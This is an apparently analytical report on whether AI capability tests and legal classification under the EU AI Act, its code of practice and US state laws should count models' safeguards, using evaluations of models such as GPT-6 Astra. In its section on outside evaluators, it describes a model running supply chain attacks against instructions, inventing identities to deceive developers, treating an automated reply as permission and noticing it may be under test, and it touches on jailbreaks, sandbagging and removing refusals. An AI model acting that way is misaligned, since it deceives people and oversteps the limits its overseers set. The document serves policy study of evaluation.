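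OpenAI does not specify in this part of the card which version of Astra it tested. It can't have been the model with ordinary public safeguards, since that product blocks the creation of exploits. The card also contains a rare direct comparison of one model at two access levels. Daybreak Blue is an access level with looser restrictions for vetted people who defend computer systems. OpenAI measured how often each model completed several kinds of security work, in percent:

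| Task | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |

With ordinary access, Astra did slightly worse on both tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only in the High tier, but it did better on both with Daybreak Blue. A regulator who tested the ordinary products would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Astra can do more than it does with Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI keeps some safeguards on even at that level. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary hacking requests.

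OpenAI also tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, where Astra had scored 100%. Known jailbreaks and variations on them produced no successful exploits. Searches for new jailbreaks did elicit some help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections in response. OpenAI thus reported results from before and after safeguards on the same benchmark, the kind of pair Bowen and colleagues had asked for, although the card gives no single score for the protected version.

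The case for the Critical label is strong but not conclusive. One condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but the card describes only two in detail, a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also tested Astra on FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber as a test on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

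The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's runs may have given Astra more time and help from other agents. OpenAI had a good reason to choose the higher tier anyway, because wrongly leaving Astra in the High tier would have given it weaker protections than it needed, while a mistaken Critical label would mostly have cost money and slowed legitimate security work.

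The label also led OpenAI to add safeguards while Astra was still in development. OpenAI says its framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only its own staff use it. The company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, monitored every session in which the model used tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It could not have based those decisions on a test of the finished product, which did not yet exist.

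Before release, OpenAI also had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The widest comparison of developers' methods dates from November 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed eight companies' reports on elicitation for their leading models. It judged them against the EU code of practice, which asks companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods.

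| Developer and model | Elicitation that the institute found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Helpful-only versions in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; tools; extra computing time; repeated improvement of prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only versions "where relevant", without naming the tests; tools; up to 12 attempts at hacking tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools; a program for running the model as an agent; 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks; no helpful-only version |
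| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

A company can run tests it doesn't report, so "none mentioned" doesn't prove that it ran none. The table also covers older models, and newer cards from Anthropic and OpenAI fill some of the gaps. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test the model's ability to run an influence campaign, which goes beyond the weapons tests listed for Sonnet 4.5. In Astra's card, OpenAI links its helpful-only version to the Critical tests in biology, which is more detail than it gave for GPT-5, but it still doesn't name the version behind its cybersecurity results.

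Google DeepMind's entry shows that a company can work hard on elicitation and still underestimate a model. On AI research tasks, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 runs of 45 minutes each, compared with 16 two-hour runs. It also gave the model 50 retries in tests for deception. Repeated attempts do not help if the model always refuses to answer, and the institute listed no version of Gemini with the refusals removed. Refusals matter more for weapons questions than for research tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse.

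Google DeepMind's thresholds don't depend on safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" as the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took steps to reduce that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI take a similar approach.

The 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* put a model in its top tier if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk given how it planned to release the model. The second condition made the classification depend partly on safeguards. A model with very dangerous abilities could stay out of the top tier if Meta planned to keep it behind effective filters, but could enter the tier if Meta planned to let anyone download it.

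xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 went further and set its main limit on misuse by how the model behaves. A model that xAI offers to customers should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. This is a condition for release rather than a measure of what the model knows, and a model could meet it by refusing reliably or by having nothing dangerous to say.

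These rules can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model can guide someone through making a biological weapon without safeguards, and answers 2 of every 100 restricted requests with them. Under the rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is above a threshold and needs strong protections before release. Under Meta's 2025 rule, it isn't in the top tier if Meta trusts the safeguards. Under xAI's rule, it passes because 2% is below its 5% limit.

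All five companies might release this model with the same filters, so the rule may make little difference at first. It would matter if someone found a jailbreak a month later and the model started answering 30 of every 100 requests. The first three companies would already have recorded that the model is dangerous without protection, and they would know they need to repair the filters. Meta would have to classify the model again, and xAI would find that the model no longer passes.

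The Chinese developers in the comparison have disclosed less. The institute found no elicitation methods for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which is consistent with the March 2025 survey by Bowen and colleagues. Outside evaluators have done some of the testing instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several such studies on its blog. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed Western models from 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models. These comparisons give a regulator an idea of what the models can do, but they cover only hacking and don't replace a developer's own tests.

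### How outside evaluators test

Outside evaluators mostly test hacking ability with the filters off. According to CyberScoop, AISI says this is its standard practice and acknowledges that the public does not get models in this form. OpenAI says AISI disables the classifiers to measure a model's underlying ability. In one of these evaluations, which also allowed internet access, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations.

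A model may still refuse some of the work when only its classifiers are turned off. For Astra, such refusals probably matter less in hacking contests than in biology, since the results below show that it readily attacked its targets.

AISI's best-known test of Astra, published on 28 September 2026, also ran with the classifiers off, but it measured what the model tends to do. It placed a pre-release version in simulations of hard hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model could keep working on the exercise or attack software outside it. A supply chain attack slips harmful code into software that other people rely on.

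Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

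Earlier results from the same project were quite different. OpenAI reports in its card for Astra that AISI saw the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The 12% and the 29.2% come from separate publications, and neither OpenAI's card nor the later coverage explains the difference. Neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model, particularly since one change to the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30.

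It is also unclear whether Astra believed the situation was real. Other language models simulated every tool and website, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. It sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the live internet. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation, but thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

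The 29.2% shows a tendency that a test with classifiers on would probably have missed, and it gives developers a reason to watch what the model does during their own work. But it is unsuitable for classification. It doesn't show that Astra can carry out such attacks against real defenders, because language models decided how the simulated developers and websites responded. It also doesn't show how often customers would see the behaviour, since OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block it.

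AISI's Zero Energy test, published on 1 December 2026, is a better measure of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test's simulated company network, which had up-to-date protections and no planted route for an attacker. AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, told each one to take control of the company's research systems, and gave it no further guidance.

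| Model | Successful runs | Median time for a successful run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault in the computer infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

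The setup resembles OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, in which a model attacks a hardened target given only a broad goal. The results also match OpenAI's tiers, since Sol, rated High, failed every time and Astra, rated Critical, succeeded every time. This independently supports the decision OpenAI made three months earlier, largely on its own evidence.

Some weaknesses in the test made it too easy. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections, and no human defenders were watching. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the models. It says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results, and Engadget reports that it regards the results as a minimum. So the test doesn't show that Astra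 could break into a well-run company, but it may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help. AISI's result and OpenAI's response can both be true, because AISI measured what the model can do and OpenAI described what customers are allowed to do with it.

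Biology testing offers a model for reporting results both with and without safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio ran its ability tests with the classifiers off. On a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. SecureBio then tested the safeguards separately. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, while Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

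## Do safeguards count when the law decides which models carry extra duties?

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by what they can do. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk category. California and New York mostly avoid the question because their laws cover companies based on computing power and revenue. None of these laws specifies which version of a model to test.

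### How a model enters the EU category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the official text of the classification rule. A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this is not a fixed level, so the threshold should rise as models improve.

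The Act leaves the detailed choice of benchmarks to later Commission rules and relies in the meantime on a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a common type of large language model, the guidelines give a rough formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

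Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations to train, so the presumption would apply.

Safeguards make almost no difference to this number. The Commission asks providers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that changes the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so it adds slightly to the total. Providers can leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Training a separate classifier presumably doesn't count either, since it doesn't change the model. Unless the total is very close to 10^25, the helpful-only model, the safety-trained model and the filtered product are all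 on the same side of the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, because they have to reserve the computers in advance. A notification can therefore arrive before the developer has a working model, let alone a second version with refusal training.

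A model below 10^25 can also belong in the category, because any model that matches the leading ones meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, however little computing it took. But as the European Commission reads the Act, providers must notify only when a model meets a computing threshold, at least until the Commission adopts further rules. An unusually efficient model could therefore be in the category without its developer having to report it.

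The Commission can designate such a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, none of which mentions safeguards. They include the model's size, its training data and computing, the kinds of input and output it handles, and evaluations of what it can do, with attention to its autonomy and tools. They also include its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

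According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A stronger filter would be new, but the Commission reassesses the model on the Annex XIII criteria, and a filter doesn't change how the model does on any of them, except perhaps by reducing its number of customers.

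| Step | Who acts | What decides it | Where a test score can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Provider notifies the Commission | Training above 10^25 operations | Nowhere |
| Contesting the presumption | Provider argues, Commission decides | Whether the model is an exception | Actual or forecast benchmark results |
| Designation | Commission | Annex XIII criteria | As one criterion among several |
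| Reassessment of a designation | Provider asks, Commission decides | New reasons, judged on Annex XIII | If new results change the picture |

### What a provider can argue

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't belong in the category. Article 52(2) requires the provider to show that "exceptionally" the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission separates two ways of doing this. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong in its case, as a company might if it used a lot of computing to train a disappointing model. Or the provider can accept that the model has such capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk.

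Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, providers can't use safeguards to support the second argument. The Commission writes that "mitigations already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for excluding a model, because the model still poses the risks and somebody has to keep assessing and reducing them. Once a model is in the category, its provider has a duty to reduce risk and can use the same safeguards to meet it. Excellent filters should therefore make the duties easier to meet, but they don't remove them. Under Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, good enough safeguards could keep a model out of the company's top tier.

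The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risks "for other reasons", but the guidelines don't give an example of a reason that would work. It is hard to see when this second argument could still succeed, so most serious challenges will have to be about capability.

The Commission has also made it difficult to win a challenge. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model is above 10^25, so a model at 8 × 10^25 needs stronger arguments than one at 1.1 × 10^25. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the challenge. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it notifies the provider. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

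In paragraph 23, the Commission counts a model's development from the large pre-training run and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model. On this reading, the base model, the helpful-only model, the safety-trained model and the model inside the product are stages of one model. The software around the product's model, such as its filters, is not one of these stages.

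The Commission chose this approach over the one in its consultation draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final guidelines, shows that the draft allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model and cited fine-tuning as an example. A provider could then have tried to argue that refusal training had produced a separate model, with its own test results and its own classification. The final text rules out that argument. It also treats a compressed or cut-down variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it was one, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

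Different rules apply if another company modifies the model. Paragraph 23 does not cover someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals. This exclusion matters mainly for open-weight models.

### A low score from a model that refuses

Paragraph 35 lists what a provider should send if it argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks for what the provider knows at the time about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including actual or forecast benchmark results. It strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the training techniques, the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can process at once. It does not ask which version of the model produced the results or how many questions that version refused.

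The invented model solved 58 of 100 expert tasks as a helpful-only model and 23 after refusal training. If the most advanced models have scored about 55, its developer could send the Commission only the score of 23 and argue that the model is far behind the leaders, without mentioning safeguards. This is the easiest way to get credit for safeguards. Paragraph 40 is the clearest rule against giving that credit, but read literally it does not apply here, because the Commission wrote it for providers who admit that their model has high-impact capabilities.

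I think this submission should still fail.

The Act's test is about capabilities, and a score of 23 with 60 refusals mainly shows that the model refused most of the exam. If the developer made the helpful-only version itself, paragraph 23 treats that version as a stage of the same model, so its score of 58 is a result for the notified model. Paragraph 35 calls for the information available to the provider, and a developer that withholds the 58 has left out the most relevant part. If the Commission accepted the developer's argument and later learned of the 58, it could reverse its decision, because the guidelines allow this when a provider's information was substantially incomplete or misleading.

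The text is less clear about a developer that never made a helpful-only version and so has nothing to hold back. That developer would still have to show that its model is an exception. The Commission could reply that 23 correct answers out of 40 attempts do not call the presumption into question, since the model might have solved most of the 60 questions it did not attempt. The Commission could also use its powers, in force since August 2026, to request information from providers and evaluate their models. Even so, a rule that is hardest on developers who have tested their models properly gives other developers a reason not to do so.

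A provider's best legal reply would start from the phrase "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2). Refusal training, unlike a filter, changes the weights, so a provider could call it a characteristic of the model itself. But the provider can usually remove the refusals with more training, and paragraph 23 of the guidelines treats the result as the same model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Until it does, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

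The court would probably also look at the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend partly on factors such as release and distribution strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails". This favours the Commission's view, since legislators who worried about people removing guardrails are unlikely to have wanted guardrails to take a model out of the category. A provider could answer that its own guardrails are unusually hard to remove and that its risk is therefore lower. That may be true, but the first route into the category depends on capability, not risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

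Some safety measures do lower capability. If a developer removes virology papers from the pre-training data, the model may never learn the material, and even a helpful-only version would then do badly at virology. Paragraph 35 invites providers to describe their "data curation", so the Commission would presumably consider this. It would rarely change the outcome, though, because high-impact capabilities depend on how the model compares with the most advanced ones in general, and a model without virology could still match them at mathematics, programming and most other things.

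Refusals will distort some submissions much more than others. If a provider submits only results from software-fixing tests, where Claude Fable 5's classifiers made almost no difference, it hardly matters whether it tested with safeguards. But a general science exam is the kind of benchmark a provider would include in a notification, and Fable 5's score on one such exam, GPQA Diamond, changed by nearly 38 points depending on how blocked questions were treated. The lower score would make a leading model look no more capable than models from several years earlier.

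Article 3(64) compares a model with the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and those records have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, for example, is about 48% or 63%, depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. A newcomer whose helpful-only model scored 55% would be ahead of Astra on one figure and behind it on the other. If the newcomer tests carefully and the Commission compares its result with those of rivals' refusing products, the newcomer could end up in the category because it was honest. Both results need to come from the same kind of model version, tested with the same kind of harness.

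The problem is harder to spot in forecasts than in finished results. A provider that notifies before training ends can only predict its model's scores, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. If the provider measured those models after refusal training, the forecast will be too low for the same reason, but it won't come with a list of refused questions that would alert the Commission.

The Commission could fix most of this with a short addition to paragraph 35. It could ask each provider to name the version it tested, report how many questions that version refused, and include any results it holds from a version without the relevant safeguards. The EU code of practice sets more specific testing duties that apply after classification, but a provider whose challenge succeeded would not have them.

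### Revisions and challenges since 2025

The guidelines do not appear to have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it probably has the year wrong. The content it describes matches the 2025 text, including the threshold of 10^23 operations for counting as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025.

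The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is used for. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The consolidated text of Articles 51 and 52 still has the 10^25 presumption and the same procedure for contesting it.

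Technical standards might eventually specify which version of a model to test. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the European Parliament keeps up to date.

No provider is publicly known to have contested a classification. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because providers send their notifications through a confidential system. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list wouldn't reveal a challenge either. It would leave out models whose providers won and include the others without mentioning the challenge.

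The Commission's first known enforcement steps were formal requests for information, which its AI Office sent to providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups of requests, one on safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and one on copyright and training data. Neither account mentions a dispute about whether a model belonged in the systemic-risk category.

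### The United States

The clearest legal statement on safeguards came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force. It required companies to report to the US federal government on "dual-use foundation models", defined as large models with broad training data that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

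The last sentence of the definition included models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to stop people from using the dangerous capabilities. It treated the danger as a property of the model and the safeguards as separate, so a company could not have avoided the classification by showing that its chatbot refused to discuss nerve agents.

An earlier phrase in the definition went further by including any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. This covers models whose refusals are trained into their weights, since a modest amount of further training can often remove the refusals. It may also cover a model that lacks a dangerous skill but could easily learn it. A test of a helpful-only version would miss such a model. In this respect, the order's definition was wider than the EU's.

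In practice, the reporting duty depended on the computing power used in training. Until the Department of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests and describe any measures they had taken to improve those results. Their reports therefore covered safeguards, but safeguards did not affect whether they had to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

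California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses training compute to decide which models it covers and has no capability test. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so refusal training counts here too. Developers of frontier models have some basic duties, and "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have more.

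A company can't avoid duties under California's SB 53 by adding safeguards or showing a low test score, but the law can still miss dangerous models. A small company that trained a very capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, whatever the model could do without its safeguards. The EU would presume that the same model carries systemic risk.

SB 53's testing requirements apply after coverage is determined. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply mitigations based on those assessments. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the assessments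 and their results.

The statute does not specify whether to assess the model with or without its safeguards. The order of the steps suggests that a developer should measure capability before applying mitigations. The law also covers risks from developing, storing and using a model inside the company, where customer-facing filters may not be running, so testing only the product would miss some of these risks. But a developer that wrote and followed a framework based on testing the product with its refusals in place could argue that it had met the letter of the law. The main constraint on that developer would be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing a low score without mentioning the refusals could well violate that ban.

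The original text of New York's RAISE Act came closer to specifying which version of a model developers must test. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe tests of whether a model could be misused or modified in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have done that by testing only the finished product. Coverage depended on computing power and on how much a company had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. As in California, the law deals with capability tests through the developer's own published framework.

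Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. Its wording may not follow California's, since New York's text changed so much between passage and final form. Developers should check whether any capability test affects who is covered, and whether a required assessment has to include a version of the model without safeguards.

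## Which versions must be tested under the EU code of practice?

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to considering, in their assessments, the most advanced version of a model, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version that many people use. These commitments are in the code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models already in the systemic-risk category, so they don't determine which models enter that category.

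A provider that has signed the code would have to continue testing its model without safeguards while it contests its classification, because its duties still apply in the meantime. A high score on those tests could undermine its case.

### What signing the code involves

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the code an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Providers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

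Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the objectives in the code's final text, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the code as creating a presumption that the provider complies with the Act, but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards, which don't yet exist for these models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore still find that a signatory tested the wrong version.

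By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the law firm UGGC Avocats, Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Commission has promised stricter controls on companies that stay out. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

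The chapter probably has no practical effect on many signatories. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can already enforce the underlying duties, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

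### What counts as "the model"

The *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the official English text) defines "model" broadly in its glossary. One model can have many versions that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with "limited or no" safeguards, and widely used versions.

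Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory can't treat these versions as optional examples. The definition covers "all model versions" that fit, so the most natural reading is that a version counts if it fits any of the three descriptions, although the "and/or" joining them could suggest a choice.

For Anthropic's 5.1 models, testing only Claude Fable 5.1 would not be enough. Fable would probably be the widely used version, Claude Mythos 5.1 would be the most advanced, and a helpful-only version would be the counterpart with few or no safeguards.

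The glossary has no test for when a version without safeguards "corresponds" to the most advanced one. Anthropic took several of its biology results for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. If the model learned a lot after that snapshot, the results would describe a weaker model than the finished one. To check, a provider could run both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the snapshot does about as well as the finished model, it is a reasonable substitute.

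These rules apply in full only to the complete risk assessment that signatories must carry out before putting a model on the market. During development, Measure 1.2 allows lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the provider chooses in advance. These tests need not follow the detailed testing rules in Appendix 3, so the provider can run them on whatever checkpoint it has.

A provider must repeat the full assessment if a later change seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 lists further post-training, new tools and more computing time per answer as examples. OpenAI found that two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A similar gain in a dangerous ability would be a strong reason to test again.

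### Bringing out the model's full ability

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to limit the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Its examples of such techniques are more computing time, looser rate limits, better supporting software, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

Providers' elicitation must also at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do and how the provider expects people to use the model, including the same kind of tools and supporting software. For example, a provider that sells a model with long-term memory can't test it only with a harness that discards the model's notes.

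The abilities of the relevant misuse actors depend on the scenario. Someone with an ordinary account can try jailbreaks, while someone who has stolen the weights can train the refusals away. Under Measure 6.1, a provider's security must at least aim to protect against groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Training away refusals would take only a small part of that budget. A provider would therefore struggle to justify tests that ignore what such groups could do with the weights, even if it argued that its security makes theft unlikely and that its tests need only match what jailbreakers can do.

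Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give testing teams adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The teams should also have enough time, and the drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and methods.

The teams also need enough engineering support to "identify and fix" software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower estimates of the model's ability. A signatory therefore can't report a model's exam score as a measure of its ability if the model refused most of the exam. Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators should receive the same access and resources.

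### From ability to the release decision

Measure 4.1 separates the danger tier that a model has reached from the decision to release it. Providers define tiers by capability and must always have at least one tier that the model has not reached. They can use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the code names:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
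- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Each provider must also describe in its own safety framework the safeguards that each tier would require.

Safeguards then count when providers decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Appendix 3.3, providers must test how well their safeguards work, including under jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and must test them more thoroughly the more the decision depends on them. A model with no dangerous abilities needs little of this testing, while GPT-6 Astra needs a lot because OpenAI relied on safeguards to release it. Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model. Appendix 1.3 lists a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails as a source of systemic risk.

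Providers must also leave a safety margin, for which the code gives no number. It has to allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that underestimated it, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off. The invented model from the hypothetical example shows how this could work. It solves 58 of 100 dangerous tasks as a helpful-only model, so it is above a tier that starts at 50, whatever filters surround it. Suppose testers who attack the product for several weeks can get it to solve 9 tasks, and the provider has set 15 as the most it will accept. The provider might want to allow for a new tool that raises the model's ability by a tenth and a jailbreak twice as effective as any that its testers found:

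9 × 1.1 × 2 ≈ 20.

The product passes without the margin and fails with it, so the provider would have to strengthen the safeguards before release.

The wording on tiers leaves one way for safeguards to affect a model's tier. Providers may "additionally incorporate" risk estimates into a tier, and these estimates usually depend on safeguards. A company could define its top tier as models that can help a novice build a weapon and whose estimated risk to the public exceeds a set level. A model with good filters would then stay out of the top tier, much as it could under Meta's 2025 framework. The company would still have to justify its tiers to the AI Office, but the wording doesn't clearly forbid such a definition.

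The main limit on misuse in xAI's 2025 framework is based on how the model behaves. Biological and chemical weapons are among the code's four named risks, so the limit would not satisfy Measure 4.1 without a capability tier alongside it.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also include the system prompt and the topics on which the provider wants the model to refuse requests.

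Measure 7.3 contains the code's clearest requirement to report on a model both with and without its safeguards. The provider must compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited" under Appendix 3.2. If the fully elicited model still refused dangerous requests, the same safeguard would be on both sides of the comparison, which would show very little. A provider could still argue that a safety-trained model is fully elicited once testers have given it good prompts and tools.

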